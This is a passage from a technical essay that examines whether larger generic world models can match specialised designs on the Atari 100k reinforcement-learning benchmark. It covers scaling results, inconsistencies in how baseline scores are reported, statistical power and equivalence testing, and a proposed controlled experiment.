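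The comparison of sizes is even less reliable, because different groups ran the two versions and the small one did suspiciously badly. In Crazy Climber it scored 7,466, below random play's 10,780. An older version of DreamerV3 has a published mean of 1.12, although its recurrent network has only 512 units and the 12-million-parameter version has at least 1,024. These two versions differ in other ways too, but a small DreamerV3 can evidently do much better than 0.37. When Lu and colleagues reran DreamerV3 with 223 million parameters, its mean was 0.81, lower than the large version's 1.25.

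A few games also dominate the means. Krull, Up 'n Down and Crazy Climber together account for just over half of the 0.88 gap. Increasing DreamerV3's size may well improve its scores on Atari 100k, but these figures can't show by how much.

They can't show whether size and structure are complements either, because nobody has trained a 200-million-parameter Drama. Wang and colleagues tried a version with about three million more parameters, doubling the number of filters in the autoencoder and the size of the memory. On four games chosen for their small objects, it did much better in Breakout and Bank Heist, about the same in Chopper Command and worse in Kangaroo.

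In Breakout, the smaller model often left the ball out of its imagined frames, while the larger one usually included it. Kim's sweep enlarged only the transformer, so it could not have revealed this kind of gain. In games with small objects, adding a few million parameters to the encoder may help more than adding hundreds of millions to the dynamics model.

Wang and colleagues also compared sequence models on their own, in a world where an agent moves around a walled five-by-five grid. Over eight frames, the error rate was 15.6% for Mamba-2, 21.3% for a GRU (the type of recurrent network in DreamerV3) and 24.7% for a transformer. Over 64 frames, Mamba-2's error was 14.2% and the GRU's was 34.7%, with wide variation between runs, while the transformer ran out of memory on an 8-gigabyte graphics card. This is better evidence that architecture matters, since the sampling method and the policy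 didn't affect the results, but they tested each type of network at only one size.

### Wider networks for estimating value

Research on model-free agents gives a fuller picture of how size interacts with training. *Bigger, Better, Faster* introduced BBF, an agent that learns a Q-function, a network that estimates how much future reward each action will bring. The network learns by moving its estimate towards a target:

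target = r₁ + γ r₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹ rₙ + γⁿ max Q(sₙ, a)

The first n terms are rewards the agent received, and γ, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. The last term is the network's estimate of what the best action would earn from there on. Errors in the network therefore get into its training targets, which doesn't happen with a world model that learns to predict recorded frames. So BBF is only indirect evidence about world models.

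Schwarzer and colleagues replaced the three-layer convolutional network in an agent called SR-SPR with a 15-layer ResNet. In a ResNet, each block of layers adds its output to its input, which makes deep networks easier to train. They then made every layer four times wider. The resulting agent had an IQM above 1.0 on Atari 100k.

SR-SPR performed best at one to two times the standard width, and its performance collapsed as the network grew further. BBF kept improving up to four times the standard width and performed about as well at eight times. For both agents, the ResNet beat the plain convolutional network at every width, even though the plain network had about 50% more parameters.

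BBF also needed several changes in training. Every 40,000 updates, it resets its final layers to random values and moves its convolutional layers halfway towards random values, which keeps the network from overfitting to early play. It uses weight decay of 0.1. Over the 10,000 updates after each reset, it also reduces n in the target from 10 to 3. A large n makes learning faster but less accurate in the end, so lowering n over time gets some of the speed of a large n and some of the accuracy of a small one. Removing any of these changes lowered the score, and Schwarzer and colleagues write that "scaling network size is not sufficient on its own".

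For these agents, extra width helped under BBF's training recipe but hurt under SR-SPR's, so the benefit of size depends on the recipe. BBF's recipe requires no knowledge of Atari, and its parts helped at least as much on 29 Atari games outside the benchmark as on the benchmark games. BBF is therefore evidence against relying on scale alone, but it supports the idea that a generic design can perform well with suitable training.

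Later work has mostly confirmed this. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes naively widening or deepening networks as harmful in many cases, because of overfitting, unstable training and a gradual loss of the ability to learn. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several remedies that came after BBF, including mixtures of experts, predicting value as a distribution over ranges, and removing the least important connections during training.

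*Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested architecture and training together, using value networks of 3, 33 and 139 million parameters to make a simulated dog and humanoid run. Ordinary dense networks got much worse as they grew, and those without residual connections (the additions that define a ResNet) collapsed. Neither residual connections nor dynamic sparse training, which keeps only some of a network's connections active and changes which ones, was enough by itself, and scaling was most stable when the two were combined.

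With a suitable design, increasing model size can help a great deal. In *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) varied the width of regularised residual networks from 256 to 4,096. Wider networks had lower error on both training and held-out data. Large batches increased held-out error in narrow networks, but wide networks could use them safely. The best batch size therefore depends on model size, as the best weight decay does in language models, so a sweep across model sizes with one fixed setting could easily misjudge some of them.

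Fu and colleagues traced the narrow networks' problem to their targets. They trained a second network only to copy the main network's targets. Even a wide second network had high held-out error when the main network was narrow, but a narrower one could match a wide main network's targets quite well. Much of the benefit of width therefore came from producing better targets. A world model trained on recorded frames can't benefit this way, because a larger network doesn't change the recording.

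### Scaling laws when data are plentiful

World models improve smoothly with size when they have enough data. In *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on up to 8.6 years of human play from Bleeding Edge, a four-against-four combat game. The dataset was large enough that training never needed to repeat a frame. As in IRIS, the transformers predicted each frame token by token.

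For each compute budget C, they looked for the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D that gave the lowest loss. The best values followed power laws:

N ∝ C^a and D ∝ C^b

They fitted the same laws to policies that learned to imitate the human players.

| Model | a (parameters) | b (data) |
|---|---|---|
| World model, 256 tokens per frame | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| World model, 540 tokens per frame | 0.62 | 0.37 |
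| Imitation policy, 540 tokens per frame | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Imitation policy, frames encoded by a small convolutional network | 0.66 | 0.34 |

With 100 times the compute, the best world model would be about 9.5 times larger if each frame is encoded as 256 tokens, and 17 times larger if it is encoded as 540. Both versions use the same type of transformer, so the best size depends on the tokenizer too. Pearce and colleagues found the same trend in recordings of a robot arm, where the best parameter count grew faster with compute as they raised the number of tokens per frame from 16 to 256.

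For the policies, feeding in frames through a convolutional network instead of as tokens appears to double the exponent, from 0.32 to 0.66. Part of this increase is an artefact of fitting the two exponents by different methods, which was necessary because the token-based policies were still improving at the end of training. When the method used for the token-based policies is applied to the policy with the convolutional network, it gives 0.47, an increase of 0.15 instead of 0.34.

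The law for the 256-token world model also closely predicted the loss of an 894-million-parameter model trained with ten times as much compute as the runs used to fit the law. But the exponents only describe how to divide compute between parameters and data, so a higher value of a doesn't mean a better design. Losses measured on different tokens aren't comparable either.

Atari 100k is also far from these conditions. At a budget of 10¹⁸ operations, the best 540-token world model had 27 million parameters. By the usual estimate of 6 operations per parameter per token, it would have trained on about 6.2 billion tokens. Each frame and its action take up 556 tokens, so the model would have seen roughly 11 million frames, 110 times as many as Atari 100k allows. Kim's 25-million-parameter transformer instead trained on the same 100,000 steps thousands of times. In the experiments of Pearce and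 colleagues, the best model size increases only because the amount of data increases too.

### What a very large world model still builds in

Dreamer 4, a world-model agent with about two billion parameters, contains built-in structure even though its designers had plenty of data and compute. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes how it learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recordings, without playing the game during training. Obtaining diamonds takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

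Dreamer 4 replaces some of the older structure. DreamerV3 compresses the past into a recurrent state, but Dreamer 4 uses a transformer because its designers thought the old architecture could not fit complex real-world scenes. They also added new structure, starting with the tokenizer. During training they hide up to 90% of the patches in each image, so the tokenizer must reconstruct the missing parts from the rest. They found that this made objects in the imagined video more spatially consistent. As in Kim's autoencoder, part of the loss compares images through a pretrained vision network.

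The dynamics model is a diffusion model that works on latents. Training mixes a true latent z₁ with random noise z₀:

z_τ = (1 − τ) z₀ + τ z₁

so that τ = 0 is pure noise and τ = 1 is the clean latent. Many models of this type learn to predict the difference z₁ − z₀, but Dreamer 4 predicts z₁ directly. The two targets carry the same information, because

z₁ = z_τ + (1 − τ)(z₁ − z₀)

and the model already has z_τ and τ. But the difference includes the noise, so a network that predicts it has to output a lot of fine, irregular detail. Small errors in that detail build up when the model generates a long video frame by frame. Predicting the clean latent avoids this. The choice adds no parameters and no information, so its benefit comes entirely from a better inductive bias.

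The loss also gives more weight to latents with less noise, using w(τ) = 0.9τ + 0.1. When the input is almost pure noise, the model can do little better than predict the average latent, so there is less to learn from those examples. Another training objective teaches the model to remove noise in large steps, so it needs only four passes to generate a frame, while typical diffusion models need 64 or more.

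The transformer's attention is also constrained. Once the policy is part of the same network, special tokens specify the task. These tokens can attend to the model's representation of the world, but not the reverse. Suppose most recordings labelled "get a diamond" end with a diamond. Without the constraint, the model could learn to predict a diamond from the label even when the policy's actions would never lead to one, and a larger network could learn this shortcut just as easily.

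These choices don't depend on the rules of Minecraft and suit almost any video in which actions affect what happens next, so they are closer to generic components than to a loss designed for the Pong ball. Hafner and colleagues also trained on far more than the two hours of play that Atari 100k allows. With only two hours, a model this large would have much less data to correct a poor choice of bias.

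## What Atari 100k comparisons can establish

Nobody has yet compared a generic world model with a specialised one under the same conditions, so P4 remains untested. Kim trained a generic model at many sizes but did not train a specialised model on the same recordings. Lu and colleagues came closest to a published test of P4 by training five specialised models on one recording and giving each the same policy learner. But they tested only Pong, used one size per design and included no generic model. For now, the only way to judge P4 is to compare Kim's scores with those from other papers, and those papers differ in much more than the world model.

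### Who collected the data

A standard Atari 100k agent must both find the rewards and collect enough examples to learn from within 100,000 actions. In Kim's recordings, an expert trained for up to 100 million steps had already found the rewards.

On Freeway, for example, DreamerV3 and STORM never found the reward, so their scores of zero are almost no evidence of how well they predict traffic. If Kim's expert crossed regularly, as a policy with that much practice probably did, the recording contains many rewarded crossings, and a policy could learn to cross even inside a mediocre model. Anyone comparing Freeway scores would then be crediting the transformer with finding a reward that the expert found.

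The same applies, to a lesser degree, to every game with late stages or rare rewards. The test no longer measures exploration, although the exploration reward was the most valuable of the three additions that Cohen and colleagues tested in Simulus.

On balance this favours the generic side, but Kim's set-up has handicaps too. Its policies never get the corrections an online agent gets from new real play. Kim also assumes that the transformer cannot simulate situations beyond its training experience, so a policy trained in the model will probably get stuck where the expert did. Nobody has measured the size of these effects. Training the specialised designs on Kim's recordings would remove the problem.

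### What 0.770 means on the human scale

Kim's median score of 0.770 puts the expert at 1, whereas the published scores of other agents put a human at 1. For a single game, the conversion is

human-normalised = expert-normalised × (expert − random) / (human − random)

The fraction is the expert's score on the human scale. Kim plots the experts' scores but doesn't list them, so the scores below are assumptions.

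| Game | Random | Human | Expert (assumed) | Expert on the human scale | 0.77 of the expert, on the human scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 20 | 1.15 | 0.89 |
| Alien | 227.8 | 7,127.7 | 1,850 | 0.24 | 0.18 |

The same 0.77 is close to human level in Pong but less than a fifth of the way there in Alien. The Alien result would still be more impressive, because it corresponds to about 1,480 points and Simulus scores 687. In Pong, a human-normalized score of 0.89 corresponds to about 10.6 points, well below the 19.9 that Simulus gets.

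Converting the median directly doesn't work either, because the conversion can change the order of the games. Suppose a policy has expert-normalised scores of 0.6, 0.77 and 0.9 in three games, and the experts score 2, 0.2 and 1 on the human scale. The policy's converted scores are 1.2, 0.15 and 0.9. The median rises from 0.77 to 0.9, and the game that had the median score now has the lowest.

The median of 0.770 can't be compared directly with the interquartile mean (IQM) of 1.092 for Simulus with ITC, because they are different statistics in different units. Kim's raw scores in all 26 games would allow both results to be put in the same units, though the difference in data would remain.

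### Two figures for one baseline

Comparisons between specialised agents are also difficult because papers can report different scores for the same agent. Kim, Sun and colleagues report an IQM of 0.487 for DreamerV3, while *NASDAQ* reports 0.54.

DreamerV3 has two sets of published scores. Hafner and colleagues first reported 18 points in Pong, but a later version of their paper has −4. Kim, Sun and colleagues use the older scores in nearly every game, and *NASDAQ* uses the newer ones. The Up 'n Down score rose from 7,567 to 46,910, which accounts for the entire rise in DreamerV3's mean from 1.12 to 1.25.

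The other reason is that the two published figures must have been calculated differently. If we take DreamerV3's average score in each of the 26 games, drop the six lowest and the six highest, and average the rest, the newer scores give 0.54, as published, but the older scores give 0.59 instead of the published 0.487. The 0.487 presumably comes from pooling individual runs, as Agarwal and colleagues recommend. The newer DreamerV3 scores 0.05 higher in the published figures but 0.05 lower when both are calculated the same way.

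Pooling all runs can give a different IQM from averaging each game's runs first. For example, four games might have two runs each, with scores of 0 and 0, 0 and 3, 0.3 and 0.3, and 2 and 2. The middle four of the eight runs are 0, 0.3, 0.3 and 2, so the pooled IQM is 0.65. The game averages are 0, 1.5, 0.3 and 2, and the middle two average 0.9. The pooled IQM discards the one lucky run, which scored 3, but that run raises its game's average to 1.5, which is one of the middle two.

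The size of the gain that Kim, Sun and colleagues report from ITC depends on how the IQM is calculated. The published IQM rises from 0.990 to 1.092, a gain of 0.10. Calculated from game averages, it rises from 1.091 to 1.131, a gain of 0.04. Pooling runs is the better method because it uses the spread between them, but a gain this sensitive to the method is an unreliable standard for judging a generic model.

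Rerunning an agent can change its score just as much. STORM's published Pong score is 11.0, but Lu and colleagues got 18.7 when they reran it. Simulus beats STORM by 8.9 points in the published Pong results but by only 2.1 in the reruns. Each rerun was a single training run, so 18.7 isn't necessarily closer to STORM's true average score than 11.0.

### Different rules and resources

Agents trained within the 100,000-action limit can still differ in the information they have and the amount of compute they use. Hafner and colleagues list many of these differences, and the table adds Kim's model.

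| | SimPLe | EfficientZero | IRIS | TWM | DreamerV3 | Kim's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches ahead before each move | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Learns when it loses a life | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Some settings differ by game | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| GPU-days | 10 | 1.2 | 7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | – |

Information about lives can help an agent a lot. In Breakout, missing the ball loses a life but no points. Kim treats each lost life as the end of an episode, so the policy learns that no more reward follows a miss. An agent without this information has to learn that a miss shortens the game, an effect that appears only much later.

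Clipping rewards to their sign can hurt or help. Kim does this, and so does the NASDAQ agent on Atari. In Breakout, the upper bricks are worth more than the lower ones, but clipping gives them all the same reward, so the policy isn't trained to prefer the upper bricks even though the final score counts their full value. Clipping can help because the sign of a reward is easier to predict than its amount.

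The amount of training per recorded step varies too. The NASDAQ agent makes two updates per real step, each on 256 recorded steps, so it uses every step about 500 times. Kim's transformers make at least 2,300 passes over their recordings. They also use 144 steps of history, compared with 64 for STORM, 20 for IRIS and 16 for TWM. If Kim's model beat IRIS, the longer history alone could explain it, without any contribution from the model's size or plain design.

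The effect of tuning is harder to see in a table of scores. Kim chose among seven depths in each game. If all seven were equally good and their measured scores differed only by chance, the highest score would on average be 1.35 standard deviations above the true value. The full effect applies only if Kim used game scores to choose the depth, but specialised designs have the same problem whenever their designers adjust settings on the 26 benchmark games. Peng and colleagues' event-prediction settings raised the mean score far more on the six games used for tuning than on the other 20. A fair comparison would give each design the same number of tuning trials and run them on games that are not used for testing.

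### How large a gap five runs can detect

*NASDAQ* gives a 95% confidence interval for each game, based on five runs. In Pong its own agent averaged 8 points, with an interval from 0 to 17. MR.Q, a model-free agent that learns by predicting its own latents, averaged 13, with an interval from 7 to 19. These intervals imply that scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation s of about 9 points. With n runs of each agent, the 95% interval for the difference between them extends on either side by

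t · s · √(2/n)

where t is 2.31 for five runs of each. This comes to about 13 points. MR.Q's lead of 5 points is therefore compatible with anything from a true deficit of 8 points to a true lead of 18. In a game like this, five runs can easily miss a gap of more than a third of the distance from random play to the human.

Averaging over 26 games reduces the uncertainty considerably. The NASDAQ agent has a mean human-normalised score of 0.93, and MR.Q has 0.91. If the games vary independently, combining the two agents' per-game intervals gives an interval of about ±0.08 around this difference of 0.02, so the true difference probably lies between −0.06 and 0.10.

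That interval includes zero, but this does not show that the two agents are equally good. If the true gap were 0.08, an experiment of this size would detect it only about half the time. An experiment with fewer runs would miss the gap more often, so if "no significant difference" counted as parity, weaker experiments would find parity more often.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof the other way round. Before the experiment, the researchers choose a margin δ, the largest shortfall they would regard as unimportant. They then conclude that the generic model matches the specialised one only if the whole interval for

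generic score − specialised score

lies above −δ. (The generic model may be better, so parity needs no upper limit.) An interval from −0.06 to 0.10 would pass with a margin of 0.10 and fail with a margin of 0.05.

Smaller margins require many more runs, because the number needed grows with 1/δ². With noise like that of the NASDAQ agent and MR.Q, two truly equal designs would need about seven runs each per game for an 80% chance of passing at a margin of 0.10, and about 26 at 0.05. Stronger agents may well vary more. Much of Simulus's mean of 1.65, for example, comes from a few games with very high scores.

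The margin also has to be smaller than the benefit of the structure being tested. ITC's published gain is about 0.10. With a margin slightly above that, the original Simulus could count as matching Simulus with ITC, and we would conclude that ITC is replaceable without having enlarged a model. The largest sensible margin for ITC is about 0.05, but 0.10 is small enough for the gap of about 0.5 between IRIS and Simulus.

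### Beyond 26 Atari games

The intervals above describe uncertainty about these 26 games only. A claim about Atari games in general is much less certain, because the effect of a design varies so much from game to game. For ITC, the per-game differences in human-normalised score have a standard deviation of 0.66. If the 26 games were a random sample of a larger collection, the average effect of ITC on that collection could lie between about −0.30 and 0.24. Kaiser and colleagues did not choose the games at random, which makes a general claim less certain still.

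The games also have a lot in common. Nearly all are two-dimensional, and each keeps the same rules and levels in training and testing. The emulator is deterministic unless researchers add randomness. Kim adds a little by starting each episode with up to 30 steps in which the player does nothing, and sampling actions from the policy adds more. Craftax generates a new map for every episode. Memorised sequences are probably more useful in Atari than in Craftax, which could make a large model look better than it is.

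Results on other benchmarks suggest that Atari 100k rankings don't carry over. In *NASDAQ*, DreamerV3 beats the NASDAQ agent on Atari 100k, with an IQM of 0.54 against 0.42. But on 28 simulated robot tasks with camera input, where the maximum score is 1,000, DreamerV3 scores 452 and the NASDAQ agent 701. The effect of a single component can also reverse. Training the NASDAQ agent to predict its rewards over the next few steps raised its Atari IQM from 0.36 to 0.42, but lowered its score from 898 to 874 on the same robot tasks when they supplied joint positions and other measurements instead of images.

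ITC's benefit varies in the same way. Kim, Sun and colleagues compared their agent with the one by Dedieu and colleagues that it builds on. In Craftax, the return rose from 5.44% to 7.09% of the maximum, a relative improvement of about 30%. In a simplified version of Space Invaders on a 10-by-10 grid, it rose from 186.2 to 188.9, or 1.4%. ITC adds so little in that version of Space Invaders that matching its benefit there through scale would not show that scale could do the same in Craftax.

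Comparisons on Atari 100k can therefore support conclusions only about that benchmark. A general claim about data-efficient world models would need results from at least one environment that changes every episode, one that is three-dimensional, and one with continuous control.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive test would have to vary size and structure together and hold everything else equal. It could go as follows.

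1. Build a plain transformer and autoencoder, then make specialised versions by adding one piece of structure at a time, such as three-dimensional positional labels or ITC's transport step. Include a complete specialised agent such as Simulus, because some parts may only work together. Give every design the same access to outside images and to other games.
2. Train each design at, say, 10, 40, 160 and 640 million parameters, enlarging the encoder as well as the dynamics model. Retune weight decay, learning rate and stopping time at every size, with the same number of trials for each design, on Atari games outside the 26.
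3. Train all of them offline on the same recordings of 100,000 actions per game. Use one recording from a skilled policy and one from an ordinary online agent, since the choice of recording mattered a great deal in the Pong tests by Lu and colleagues. Then train the same policy learner inside each frozen model for the same number of imagined steps, and publish raw scores for complete games.
4. Repeat the comparison in the online loop, with each agent starting from no data. Use the same exploration reward, replay method and number of updates per real step throughout.
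5. Fix the margin, the summary statistic and the number of runs in advance. The statistic matters because DIAMOND beats STORM on IQM, by 0.641 to 0.561, but does slightly worse on the optimality gap, the average shortfall below human level (0.480 against 0.472). Choose the size of the generic model on the tuning games and test it with new runs.

The three strengths of the substitution claim would then need different results:

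| Claim | Difference to measure | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement | Large generic model − small generic model | Whole interval above 0 |
| Parity | Large generic model − specialised model at its usual size | Whole interval above −δ |
| Redundancy | Large specialised model − large generic model | Whole interval below δ |

Suppose the generic model scores 0.50 when small and 0.98 when large, while the specialised model scores 1.00 at its usual size and 1.20 when large. Each difference between scores has an interval of ±0.06, and the margin is 0.10. The generic model has clearly improved with scale. It also passes the test for parity with the specialised model at its usual size, because it trails by 0.02, or at most 0.08 given the interval, which is within the margin. The test for redundancy fails because structure still adds between 0.16 and 0.28 to the large model's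 score, which is more than the margin.

In this example the benefit of structure falls from 0.50 in the small model to 0.22 in the large one, so size has replaced part of that benefit. Confirming such a fall requires comparing two differences, which doubles the variance, so the same precision takes twice as many runs.

The offline and online stages could give different results. If the generic model matched the specialised one offline but fell behind online, it would predict well from good data but give the agent less help in finding such data. If it matched the specialised one only online, fresh data might be making up for a weaker model, as seems to happen in some of the agents whose frozen models made poor simulators.

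The compute required is high but within reach of a large laboratory. Two designs at four sizes, with seven runs in each of 26 games, come to 1,456 runs per stage. At half a GPU-day per run, the figure Hafner and colleagues give for DreamerV3, that is about 730 GPU-days. The largest models would take much longer, and tuning would add to the total.

### Why start offline?

There is a good argument for starting with a controlled offline test, as Kim does, because the online loop mixes the effects of the model, the policy and the data. Kim's test is suitable for comparing sizes of one design, and differences between papers in data, score scales and baselines don't affect that comparison. Kim acknowledges that the online loop remains to be tested and expects a new difficulty there, because networks can gradually lose their ability to learn as the data change.

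The argument does not support Kim's broader conclusion that "future progress lies as much in precise scaling strategies as in architectural innovation". Comparing the two requires results for both, and the experiments varied only scaling. Architectures could be compared without waiting for the online loop, by training STORM, Simulus and the other specialised designs on Kim's 26 recordings, with the same encoder data and policy learner, and scoring them in the same way. This would require no new training data and would directly test parity for offline learning.
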